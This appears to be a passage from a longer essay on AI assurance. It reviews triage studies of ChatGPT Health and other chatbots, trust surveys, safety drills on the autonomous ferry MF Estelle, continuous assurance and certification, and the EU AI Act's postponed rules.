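Two days after the launch, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing ChatGPT Health on triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 medical scenarios, each written in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood test results. Over three days, the team ran each of the 60 cases 16 times, for a total of 960 runs, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles such as a lack of insurance, and whether a friend or relative had offered a misleading opinion.

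Each time, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three doctors had set the correct levels using published guidelines. Half of the cases had a single correct answer.

| Correct advice | Cases | Runs | Correct | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 128 | 35% | Too urgent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% | |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% | |
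| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% | Not urgent enough |

News reports focused on the last row, in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52 percent of emergencies, rating them as less urgent than they were. That figure comes from only two conditions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 runs and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic, in 5 of 32. In a separate check on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, it made no such mistake in 128 runs.

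Pooling all six conditions gives a rate of 17 percent instead of 52. Neither number estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, because the six were not chosen to represent the emergencies people ask about. The test is much better evidence of a specific fault. The asthma patient had used his inhaler four times without relief. ChatGPT Health's explanations identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing, but it advised him to see a doctor in the next day or two.

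The results on suicide risk are more troubling. ChatGPT is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line when someone describes suicidal thoughts, but the banner appeared for only 4 of 14 such cases. One patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 runs when he described only his feelings, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal blood results, which have no bearing on whether a suicidal person needs a crisis line. In both versions the chatbot advised him to see someone within two days, which the doctors had accepted as a reasonable answer.

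### OpenAI's reply and a retest

OpenAI called the study "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). A spokesperson said the product was meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions (Medical Economics, *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test*, 2026). The researchers had allowed only one message, banned clarifying questions and required the answer to be a letter from A to D.

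This objection has merit. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same 60 cases. ChatGPT Health was not tested. The researchers varied whether the case kept its original wording or read like a patient's message, and whether the model had to answer with a letter. The table gives the results for the four emergency cases.

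| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Like a patient's message | Letter | 21% |
| Like a patient's message | Free text | 50% |

The rate therefore depends heavily on the format. When models answered patient-style messages in their own words, every answer scored as under-triage still told the patient to see a doctor soon, usually the same day. Many added a condition, such as going to the emergency department if a home test showed high ketones, the acids that build up in ketoacidosis. Two of the six models also acted as judges and had to reduce each of these plans to one letter, and they chose the letter for 24 to 48 hours.

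However, when the asthma case came without test results, most models failed it in every format. The doctor who audited the retest did not think the emergency department was the only defensible answer for that patient, but Ramaswamy told NBC News that any doctor would send him there. The more cautious answer seems right for a product that cannot listen to his chest, because he could die if he goes too late, while going too early means losing an evening and may mean a large bill.

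OpenAI's objection also does not explain the missing banners. A person who mentions an overdose should not have to answer follow-up questions before seeing a crisis line.

Other tests of newer models found fewer missed emergencies, though they used different questions. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which compared answers to questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, compared with 8 cases for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 cases for Grok 4.1. The models' confidence ratings do not help identify such mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 emergencies they under-triaged.

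### The Oxford experiment

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Oxford researchers Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people make better decisions. They recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

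The team randomly assigned people to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The team collected 600 answers from each group.

When given the full scenario directly, the models identified a relevant condition 95 percent of the time. When participants described the case themselves, the models mentioned one in only about 69 percent of conversations. Fewer than 35 percent of the participants' final answers included a relevant condition. People who used their usual sources instead of the models had 1.76 times the odds of naming one.

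The transcripts show how the information was lost. In 16 of the 30 that the team read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress might be the cause, which kept the model from suggesting other explanations. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of which were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones. Small differences in wording could also change the advice greatly. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in similar terms, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

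More medical knowledge would not have fixed this. The models could identify the illness when someone else had selected and organised the facts, but patients need help doing that. A good triage nurse asks about symptoms the patient has not thought to mention and makes sure the most important advice stands out. A model that can't do this is unfit for advising the public, even if its medical knowledge is sound.

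The explanation is less complete for the choice of care, because the models alone chose the right level only 56 percent of the time. Many people would therefore have received wrong advice even if they had described everything perfectly. People who used the models were right about 43 percent of the time, roughly the same as those who did not. With 600 answers per group, the study could easily have missed an improvement of five percentage points, but it rules out a large one for these models.

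Two kinds of test without human participants failed to predict these results. Models sometimes scored above 80 percent on exam questions about the same conditions for which people using them scored below 20 percent. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a chatbot playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 percent of the time, far more often than real people did, and the scenarios they did poorly on were mostly different.

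All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing details. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' retest, 37 percent of the free-text answers included at least one direct question to the patient. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released to free users in May 2026, is better at asking for context and recognising when someone needs urgent care. Physicians rated its answers above those that other physicians had written with unlimited time and access to the internet.

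This impressive result suggests that the model's advice has improved. But the physicians judged written answers, and the Oxford participants often failed to act on good answers. OpenAI also reports that the share of health answers with a possible factual error fell by 71 percent in two months. It gives no starting rate, so the share could have fallen from 10 percent to about 3 percent, or from 1 percent to about 0.3 percent.

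### Widespread use without widespread trust

The number of people who ask ChatGPT about their health kept growing after the Mount Sinai study, but that does not show that they trust it. The best evidence on the difference between use and trust is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It found that 66 percent of people used AI regularly, but only 46 percent were willing to trust it. At least 20 percent of respondents were therefore regular users who were unwilling to trust AI or undecided.

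In the 17 countries the survey compared over time, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54 to 67 percent between 2022 and 2024, while the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52 to 43 percent. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people who use AI more see more of its limitations. If so, some of the lost trust was probably excessive, and the decline may be a step towards calibrated trust.

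People who say they are wary of AI may still use it carelessly. Two in three employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it, and more than half had made mistakes because of AI. These figures may not apply to health. People might check health advice more carefully than a report for their manager because it concerns their own bodies, or less carefully because they don't know how to check it.

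Healthcare was the most trusted use of AI in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, with 52 percent of respondents willing to trust it. But they were answering about AI that informs decisions about diagnosing and treating patients. Someone could be happy for a hospital to use such a system and still distrust a chatbot, or the reverse.

Trust was most strongly associated with people's confidence in the safeguards around AI and in the organisations that develop and use it. A survey taken at one time cannot prove that better safeguards would raise trust, but the result fits Knowles and Richards' theory that the public trusts institutions rather than algorithms. Only 43 percent of respondents thought existing laws were adequate.

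### People with no doctor to ask

The best argument for releasing medical chatbots early is that many people have nobody else to ask. Girish Nadkarni, the senior researcher on the Mount Sinai study, told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real". About seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT happen outside normal clinic hours, according to OpenAI data reported by Medical Economics. More than 580,000 messages a week come from places more than 30 minutes' drive from a hospital. Fortune (2026) suggested that more Americans might turn to ChatGPT after losing their health insurance when federal subsidies expired.

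The argument is convincing for some purposes. A chatbot can explain a confusing test result or help someone appeal against an insurer's refusal, and mistakes in these tasks will often come to light before they do much harm. A chatbot may also save lives in emergencies, for example by telling someone far from a hospital to call an ambulance when they would otherwise have tried to sleep off the symptoms of a stroke. ChatGPT Health recognised stroke every time in the Mount Sinai test.

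But a person without a doctor can usually still use a search engine. The Oxford study compared chatbots with people's usual sources, and the chatbots of 2024 did not help people choose better care. Current models may well do better, which is a reason to repeat the experiment, since the argument depends on whether they do.

The chatbot's mistakes may also most affect people who have no doctor. In cases that needed only rest at home, ChatGPT Health wrongly recommended a medical appointment in 61 of 64 runs when given symptoms alone, and in 22 of 64 when also given test results. People who never see a doctor have few test results to enter, so the chatbot is more likely to wrongly recommend an appointment they can't afford. Connecting medical records won't help them much either, because they have few to connect.

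Her lack of choice also makes a missed emergency more dangerous. She may have to act on the chatbot's advice alone, whereas a patient with a doctor can get a second opinion first. She depends on the chatbot as Omar depends on the lift, but her need for it is not evidence that its advice is good. Governments and insurers might also treat the chatbot as a substitute for the clinics she lacks, which would make her dependence permanent.

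Taking chatbots away from people like her would probably do more harm than good. Kalra and Groves similarly argued that waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars would lead to more deaths. But testing the chatbots would have caused little delay. The Mount Sinai team ran its whole test in three days, and the Oxford team collected its data in under eight weeks. OpenAI took more than six months to extend ChatGPT Health from its first users to all American adults, which was enough time for a study of real users.

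### Testing the advice on the people who need it

The most useful study would repeat the Oxford experiment with a current model and include many people who have no regular doctor. It would compare the chatbot with the sources these people use now, and count separately how often each group chose too little care and too much. It would need about 800 answers per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement in correct decisions from 43 to 50 percent. Paying participants the Oxford study's rate of £2.25 each would cost a few thousand pounds.

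Simulated emergencies would still be useful for checking each new version of a model, because researchers can run them in days. They should cover many conditions rather than many variations of two. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing the patient's answers in advance, so that the model can ask questions before it gives advice. The crisis banner needs its own test before every release, with irrelevant details such as blood results added to the messages.

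Neither kind of test can show what happens to real patients. The connected records could help, because they may show whether someone the chatbot told to wait was in hospital two days later. With users' permission, OpenAI could let independent researchers look for such cases. Comparing those conversations with similar ones that ended well would show which advice to correct first.

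## Autonomous ferries and industrial AI: assurance before and during use

The developers of a small self-driving ferry in Trondheim, Norway, were more cautious than OpenAI was with health advice. They worked with regulators, residents and an assurance company during the ferry's development, and kept a qualified person aboard for every crossing of its public trial. A second ferry, based on the same design, has carried passengers in Stockholm since 2023.

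The Stockholm ferry steers and docks itself, but in 2026 it still had an operator aboard. The company that runs it wants to move the operator to a control room on land. Most of what researchers know about whether this would be safe comes from drills for fires and people falling overboard.

### From a disputed footbridge to a ferry

The ferry began as an alternative to a bridge. In *The Ecosystem of Trust (EoT)* (2023), Glomsrud and Bach recount that a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology objected to a new footbridge because it would block the vintage boats that used the canal, and that residents had similar objections to more bridges and roads. The university started a research programme on self-driving ferries, and the company Zeabuz grew out of it. DNV, a Norwegian company that assesses risk in shipping and other industries, joined as the assurance provider. Glomsrud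 and Bach both work at DNV.

The project also consulted potential passengers. *The Role of a Human Host Onboard of Urban Autonomous Passenger Ferries* (Pantelatos, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) describes table discussions, virtual-reality sessions and trips on a working prototype, milliAmpere2. Participants worried about accidents, and about crime, violence and vandalism on a boat with nobody in charge. They discussed cameras and a way to call an operator on land. The prototype sometimes stopped on the water for no obvious reason, and passengers wanted to know why.

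In the public trial, from 21 September to 9 October 2022, milliAmpere2 carried about 1,500 passengers on some 500 automatic crossings of a 100-metre canal, at roughly walking pace (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024, *Dataset on passenger acceptance during autonomous ferry public trials*). A "safety host" with a maritime certificate was aboard for every crossing, as Norwegian rules required. Passengers rated the ferry's safety and trustworthiness in questionnaires before and after the trip, and 884 completed both. Researchers also interviewed 164 passengers after they got off. *User Experience of Autonomous Ferries* reports that their experience depended on how the ferry moved and docked, whether they could tell what it was about to do, and how easily they could get on and off.

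This was a good way to learn how passengers felt, but not whether the ferry was safe. If there were no serious failures on any of the 500 crossings, the formula for driverless taxis would give 95 percent confidence only that such failures happen less than once in 167 crossings. A route with 100 crossings a day could still have one every other day. The result would also apply only to a ferry with a host aboard to prevent trouble.

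### The imagined ferry

Glomsrud and Bach use the Trondheim project to imagine two futures for a crewless ferry. In one, the developers involve residents and regulators from the start, commuting times halve, and new homes and offices go up across the water. In the other, a few engineers build the ferry alone, hardly anybody boards it, and the company gives up. Because both futures are hypothetical, they illustrate the argument for early consultation but are not evidence for it.

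The paper's characters are also fictional. Bob lives across the water from his job. He decides against the ferry after his old friend Alice tells him she felt unsafe on it. Then a new colleague, Carol, explains its safety mechanisms in detail, and he gives it a chance. On board, he sees a safety certificate. When the waves grow, a remote operator tells the passengers that this is normal and will soon pass, and it does. Glomsrud and Bach conclude that Bob has trusted the ferry "correctly".

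The story is less reassuring than intended. Bob's best evidence comes from Carol, who is hardly independent because she helped develop the ferry in her previous job. The ride would be as smooth and the voice as calm on a ferry with a broken fire system. By Jacovi and colleagues' test, Bob's trust is warranted only if the people who issued the certificate would have refused it to such a ferry, and he doesn't know whether they would have.

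More importantly, they argue that too much trust is more dangerous than too little. Developers expect people to distrust a new machine, and can see it when the ferry sails half empty. Excessive trust develops later, once the ferry is part of everyone's routine, and is much harder to notice. An operator might skip the boarding checklist because nothing has ever gone wrong. Organisations can also over-trust each other, when each assumes that another has done the checks.

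This argument is persuasive for a ferry. If residents distrust it, they drive around the water as before and the company loses money, but if an operator trusts it too much, a passenger may drown. Distrust can do more harm when the technology would replace something more dangerous. For example, distrust of driverless taxis could lead to more deaths if the taxis crash much less often than human drivers.

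The consultations in Trondheim slightly support the argument. Pantelatos and colleagues found that participants saw a human host as less important as the sessions went on, especially after the immersive ones. They may have learned, correctly, that the ferry could manage a short crossing in sheltered water. But calm trips, like Rosa's uneventful lift rides, could not show them how much a host would matter in an emergency.

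### Still one operator aboard in Stockholm

The Stockholm ferry MF Estelle, which can carry 24 passengers, launched in June 2023 with a captain aboard to oversee it, according to Euronews' *Self-driving electric commuter ferry takes to the water on its maiden voyage* (2023). Torghatten, the Norwegian company that runs it, said then that its ultimate goal was a fully self-driving ferry monitored from shore. Øyvind Smogeli of Zeabuz, which supplied the automation, promised that in Stockholm "we will prove that this technology is mature and ready".

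Vision Systems Design's *Norwegian Maritime Company Develops Autonomous Ferry* reported that the plan in early 2024 was to switch completely to remote supervision by the end of that year. New Atlas described a trial in which a control room in Trondheim, about 600 kilometres away, had a copy of the ferry's bridge.

The switch did not happen on schedule. *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries* (Costa, Bram and colleagues, 2026) describes MF Estelle as typically carrying one operator and having no dedicated control centre on land. The operator starts each trip. The ferry then raises its ramp, crosses and docks by itself, and the operator can take over if necessary.

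One reason to move the operator ashore is to save money, because a single control centre could supervise several ferries with fewer people. Park, Johnsen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Remote Operations of Automated Passenger Ferries*, held a workshop with MF Estelle's operator to find out what could go wrong. The critical scenarios included a fire on the ferry, a collision in heavy traffic and a fire in the control centre, which could leave several ferries unsupervised at once.

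The connection between ship and shore can also fail. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, studied remote navigation on inland ships. It concluded that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse unless the ship has a reliable fallback for a lost connection, such as holding its position automatically. Zeabuz has planned fallbacks that include going to the nearest safe spot on shore and dropping anchor, but neither would help a passenger who had fallen overboard.

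### A life vest in the canal

Bram, Costa and colleagues (2025) ran three man-overboard drills on MF Estelle for *Reframing Procedures and Teamwork for Man Overboard (MOB) Scenarios*. Three mariners took part, with a life vest in the water as the casualty. In two drills, one operator did everything. In the third, a second mariner steered from the bridge with the windows covered, using only cameras and other instruments, as an operator on land would have to.

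Operators working alone had to steer towards the life vest from the bridge, then run out on deck to prepare a rescue pole and sling. By the time they got there, the vest had drifted away, so they went back and tried again. One operator left the ferry's automatic positioning on and forgot to cut the power. The system restarted the thrusters to hold the ferry in place, which pushed the vest away from the ferry.

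When a second person steered as a simulated remote operator, the first could stay at the rescue gate. But the operator struggled to find the vest on the camera feeds, and the person on deck had to keep calling out its direction and distance. The ferry's lidar, which detects objects with laser light, did not pick up the vest, although the mariners said the lidar could detect birds and canoeists. They also thought a real person would be easier to see than a vest.

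Three drills with a life vest cannot show how often a rescue would fail. The conditions were also mostly easy, in daylight with little traffic, and the "remote" operator was on the ferry's own covered bridge and could feel the ferry move. A rescue would probably be harder in the dark, with the operator hundreds of kilometres away. Bram and colleagues concluded that the current rescue procedure would still need at least one person aboard.

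Costa and colleagues then ran an exercise with no crew. Three researchers played the passengers and three members of the Stockholm Fire Department played the rescuers, while one operator on the covered bridge acted as captain. First a dummy fell overboard, then a simulated fire broke out in the battery compartment, and finally the operator lost control of the ferry, which drifted towards another object.

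The rescuers recovered the dummy and towed the ferry, but they estimated that in a real emergency a boat would take about 15 minutes to arrive, or up to 45 if crews were busy elsewhere. They had to jump onto a ledge and open the emergency gate to board. They were also uneasy about having to operate an unfamiliar vessel, and one said they were "not mariners to a 100 percent."

The exercise also assumed equipment that MF Estelle did not have. In the scenario, the operator could trigger the fire-suppression system from land, but on the real ferry somebody has to do it aboard. The exercise also assumed that the operator knew exactly how many passengers there were and could track anyone in the water. Costa and colleagues list these assumptions, and one member of the team works for Torghatten, so they had little reason to exaggerate the ferry's problems. The exercise is useful evidence about how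 rescuers and a remote operator would work together, but it can't show that MF Estelle is ready to sail without crew.

### An assurance case for sailing without crew

An assurance case would make such gaps harder to miss. A first version for an uncrewed MF Estelle might look like this:

- **Claim:** the ferry can carry passengers along its present route with no crew aboard, without unacceptable risk of harm.
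- **Operating limits:** up to 24 passengers, in daylight, good visibility and light wind, with one operator on land watching this ferry and no other.
- **Evidence:**
  - It avoids other boats and docks safely. *Logs of trips since 2023, including every time the operator took over.*
  - It reaches a safe state if the connection fails. *Tests that cut the connection at different points on the route.*
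  - Passengers survive a fall into the water. *The man-overboard drills.*

The last piece of evidence does not support its claim, because in the drills people on deck did the rescuing and the lidar missed the casualty. With nobody aboard to help, a passenger in the water may have to wait 15 to 45 minutes for a boat, and in near-freezing water people can lose the use of their hands in about ten minutes. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, computer scientists who study assurance, use the word "defeater" for a doubt that, if it holds, makes a claim unjustified. The doubt about rescue defeats the main claim as well, because a ferry is not safe if falling off it is likely to be fatal, however many smooth crossings it has logged.

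The quickest fix is to limit the claim to trips with a trained operator aboard, which is how the ferry runs now. Even the narrower claim needs work, because the lone operators in the drills had so much trouble. A second person on land could steer during a rescue, and the ferry could cut its thrusters automatically when somebody opens the rescue gate.

Restoring the original claim would require new equipment, such as sensors that reliably find a person in the water, lifebuoys that launch by themselves, and a ladder that folds down the side. The company would then have to repeat the drills with a dummy of realistic weight, at different times of day, and with a time limit set in advance. The drills should also cover passengers who can't climb a ladder. If 29 rescues in a row succeeded, the company could be 95 percent confident that the method works at least nine times in ten. Showing that it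 works at least 99 times in 100 would take about 300 successes in a row, as with driverless cars and school buses.

Adding a remote control for the fire-suppression system would be only a partial fix, because a fire might damage the control's connection. Firefighters in the exercise suggested putting a simple, standard panel on every uncrewed ferry, with a few buttons for critical actions. Rescuers would have to be able to use it easily, but it would also need protection against passengers pressing the buttons out of boredom.

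### Why one certificate is not enough

Suppose the new equipment passes every test and a regulator certifies the uncrewed ferry in June. In September, the company updates the software to make it better at recognising kayaks, and it becomes slightly worse at recognising swimmers. In January, there is ice on the canal. The ferry still has its certificate, but the tests behind it covered neither the updated software nor ice.

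Inspectors check Rosa's lift every year because its cables and brakes wear out. This wear is gradual and fairly predictable, so an annual visit usually catches it in time. But a software update can change a ferry's behaviour overnight, as Tesla's updates do with its cars. A ferry's operating conditions can also change while its software stays the same, for instance if the city allows more boats on the canal.

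Banning updates after certification would keep the evidence valid for longer, but it would also leave known faults in service, including security holes, and would not address the ice.

### Continuous assurance

DNV proposes continuing to collect evidence for as long as a system is in use. It set out its method in a 2023 recommended practice, RP-0671, and developed the argument in a March 2026 position paper. DNV's *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* describes assurance as "continuous, adaptive, system-wide, and evidence-based". It proposes combining assurance cases with the routines that software teams already use to release, monitor and replace AI models.

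DNV (2026) breaks this down into four parts:

1. A model of the whole system, including the people who use it, the equipment around it and the conditions it works in.
2. A risk assessment that divides the system into manageable pieces and takes account of what nobody yet knows.
3. A structured argument that links each claim to evidence and states its assumptions.
4. Monitoring during use, with regular updates to the evidence and a fresh look at the risks.

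The man-overboard drills support the first part. Automatic positioning restarted the thrusters, as its designers intended. The danger came from the combination of the automation, an operator who had run out on deck and a casualty floating beside the hull. Nobody would have found it by testing the navigation software alone.

DNV gives model updates, changes in the data and changes in operating conditions as general reasons to review the evidence again. Its announcement does not set limits at which a system should be taken out of service, and these would have to differ between, for example, a ferry and a power station. The table shows possible limits for an uncrewed MF Estelle.

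| What the company monitors | What triggers a reassessment | What stops uncrewed trips |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | Any change to navigation or detection | A new version that has not passed the rescue and docking tests |
| Detection of people in the water | One missed dummy in a surprise test | A second miss before engineers have explained the first |
| Connection to land | More interruptions than in the original tests | A fallback that fails even once |
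| Remote operator | Slow responses in unannounced drills | No qualified operator on duty |
| Conditions on the canal | A new type of traffic | Ice, fog or wind outside the tested limits |

The company should set these limits before service begins, when it has less to lose by choosing strict ones. It should also give the authority to stop the ferry to someone other than the manager responsible for the timetable. The service can continue after a stop if the company still has operators who can go back aboard. If it has let them go, passengers may depend on the ferry when it is least safe.

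The detection test needs a dummy because the ferry's software can't record a person it has failed to detect. If the company monitored only the software's own records, it would see no missed detections even if a sensor missed every swimmer. Hospitals have the same problem when a sepsis model fails to raise an alert. Monitoring therefore has to include a way to find out what was actually there that does not depend on the system itself.

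Monitoring cannot replace testing before launch. If a company releases an autonomous ferry early and relies on monitoring to find faults, it may discover one only after someone has drowned. Bach argues in *The role of stakeholders in fostering and maintaining trust* that where health or safety is at stake, safeguards must be in place before anyone is expected to deal with an AI system.

DNV sells assurance, so it gains if companies believe they need it continuously. That is a reason to be wary of its larger claims, though not to reject its argument, since software updates do make old evidence less relevant. Glomsrud and Bach call assurance "the only proven and available way" to help maintain correct trust, although their paper contains no experiment that compares it with anything else. They also thank Smogeli, of the company that automated the ferry, for a critical review of an earlier draft.

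### How far anyone can be confident in an AI component

DNV is optimistic that established methods can cope with AI, but Bloomfield and Rushby are less so. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they point out that engineers have traditionally assured critical components by understanding their behaviour almost completely. They consider this infeasible for machine learning because nobody can trace how a large trained model will respond to every input.

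They therefore recommend trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that can overrule it. For example, if an AI adjusts the temperature of a chemical reactor to save energy, a conventional cut-out can switch off the heat above a fixed limit, whatever temperature the AI sets. Engineers can test the cut-out thoroughly because it needs only a thermometer and a switch. They don't have to prove that the AI will never set the temperature too high, but they do have to show that the limit is right and that switching off the heat is safe.

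This is harder on a canal. A device that stops the ferry before it hits a swimmer must first detect the swimmer, which is the task that required AI in the first place. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this problem, and their partial remedies include using several different detection methods, so that they are less likely to all make the same mistake, and dividing the operating conditions into small, well-defined sets. A low speed limit also helps, because it reduces the harm when detection fails.

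*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) argues that confidence in an assurance case cannot be expressed as a single number. Reviewers should ask how well the evidence supports the claim, how hard anyone has tried to refute it, and what doubts remain. For MF Estelle, a figure such as "95 percent confidence" could describe the results of 29 rescue drills, but not the chance that everyone had overlooked the fire system.

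DNV, like Bloomfield and Rushby, judges the whole system rather than the AI alone. They disagree mainly about how far to rely on evidence about the AI component. Where a failure could kill, Bloomfield and Rushby's caution seems the better starting point, and a company that can fit a simple cut-out should do so before paying for years of monitoring. Monitoring is still necessary where no simple safeguard exists.

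### When the AI comes from another company

MF Estelle's operator knows who made the ferry's navigation system and can ask for changes, but many industrial companies know much less about the AI they use. For example, a factory operator might buy software that advises technicians on repairs, built on a general-purpose language model that a third company trained on text from thousands of sources. The factory operator couldn't inspect the model or its training data, and the software's seller might not be able to either.

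If the second company replaces the model, the advice can change without anybody at the factory touching the software. The model's maker may have tested it on thousands of questions, but probably none about that factory's machines. The seller may assume that the maker tested it, and the factory may assume that the seller did. Glomsrud and Bach describe this kind of misplaced trust between organisations.

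A general-purpose model also makes it difficult to state what the system is for, whereas a ferry that crosses one canal has clear operating limits. Technicians who find the repair software helpful may start asking it about chemical leaks, and it will probably answer. An assurance case that covers only repairs gives them no protection unless the factory blocks or tests other uses.

The factory can reduce these risks by requiring in its contract notice before the model changes, time to test the new version, and the right to keep the old one until the tests are finished. A small customer may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, especially if its competitors are buying the software without them. In that case, it should keep the paper manuals and use the software only where a technician can check the advice before acting on it.

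### Who checks, and who pays

Independent certification could spare each customer from doing all this alone, but the company that wants the certificate usually pays for it. That gives the certifier a reason to be lenient, or at least to avoid a reputation for refusing certificates. Shipping has long had this problem, because shipowners pay the classification societies that inspect their vessels. The arrangement can work if insurers and governments stop accepting certificates from careless societies. It would work better if a regulator chose the certifier and the company paid a fixed fee whatever the result. Insurers could also pay, because they lose money when a certificate is wrong.

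A certifier's competence is just as important, as the FAA's reliance on Boeing's knowledge showed. After one exercise on MF Estelle, firefighters pointed out that rescuers need handles on the outside of the hull. A machine learning expert could miss this even after months of examining the ferry's software. A certifier would need engineers, mariners and rescuers, and few organisations employ all three.

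Early experience with independent AI audits has been mixed. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission a yearly independent audit of certain hiring software and publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and the students found only 18 published audits. The law lets employers decide whether it covers their software, so outsiders can't tell which of the employers without a published audit broke it. Nearly all the published audits reported results on the acceptable side of a common threshold for discrimination. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private.

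A trial in Singapore gave more encouraging evidence of what testers can do. The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025) matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants found that tests had to be designed for each particular use, that suitable test data rarely existed beforehand, and that checking only the final output might not be enough. Good testing is therefore likely to be slow and expensive, and a cheap certificate that covers every use of a product probably isn't worth much. Because the organisations had volunteered, the pilot can't show how well testers could assess a company that wanted to hide problems.

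### The European Union's postponed rules

The EU's AI Act makes many of these ideas legal duties for AI that it classes as high-risk. Providers must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and monitor their systems after sale. A substantial change to a system generally requires a new assessment. However, providers may carry out the assessment themselves for hiring and most other high-risk uses outside regulated products.

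In 2026 the EU postponed these duties. For stand-alone uses, including hiring, credit scoring and parts of critical infrastructure, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Marine equipment falls under separate EU legislation, and the Act's high-risk duties do not apply to it directly. The delay therefore has little effect on when MF Estelle may sail without crew.

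Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards were not ready, and that some countries had not yet appointed the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act relies on. Companies would have had to spend money on compliance without knowing what it required. Small companies would have suffered most, since they can't afford to do the work twice. A rushed certificate from an unprepared assessor might also have given the public more confidence than the evidence justified.

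Opponents replied that people would go without the protections while companies kept selling the systems. The delay also rewards companies that did nothing to prepare, and it may lead them to expect another. It could still matter after the new dates, because the Act generally covers high-risk systems already in use by the deadline only if their design later changes significantly. A company that launches in 2027 could therefore avoid duties that would have applied to the same product under the original timetable.

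The missing standards were a good reason to postpone the detailed paperwork, but a weaker reason to postpone everything. Even without a European standard, a company can record which version of its software is running, report serious accidents and name the person who can switch the system off. The EU could have kept the original dates for duties like these and delayed the rest.
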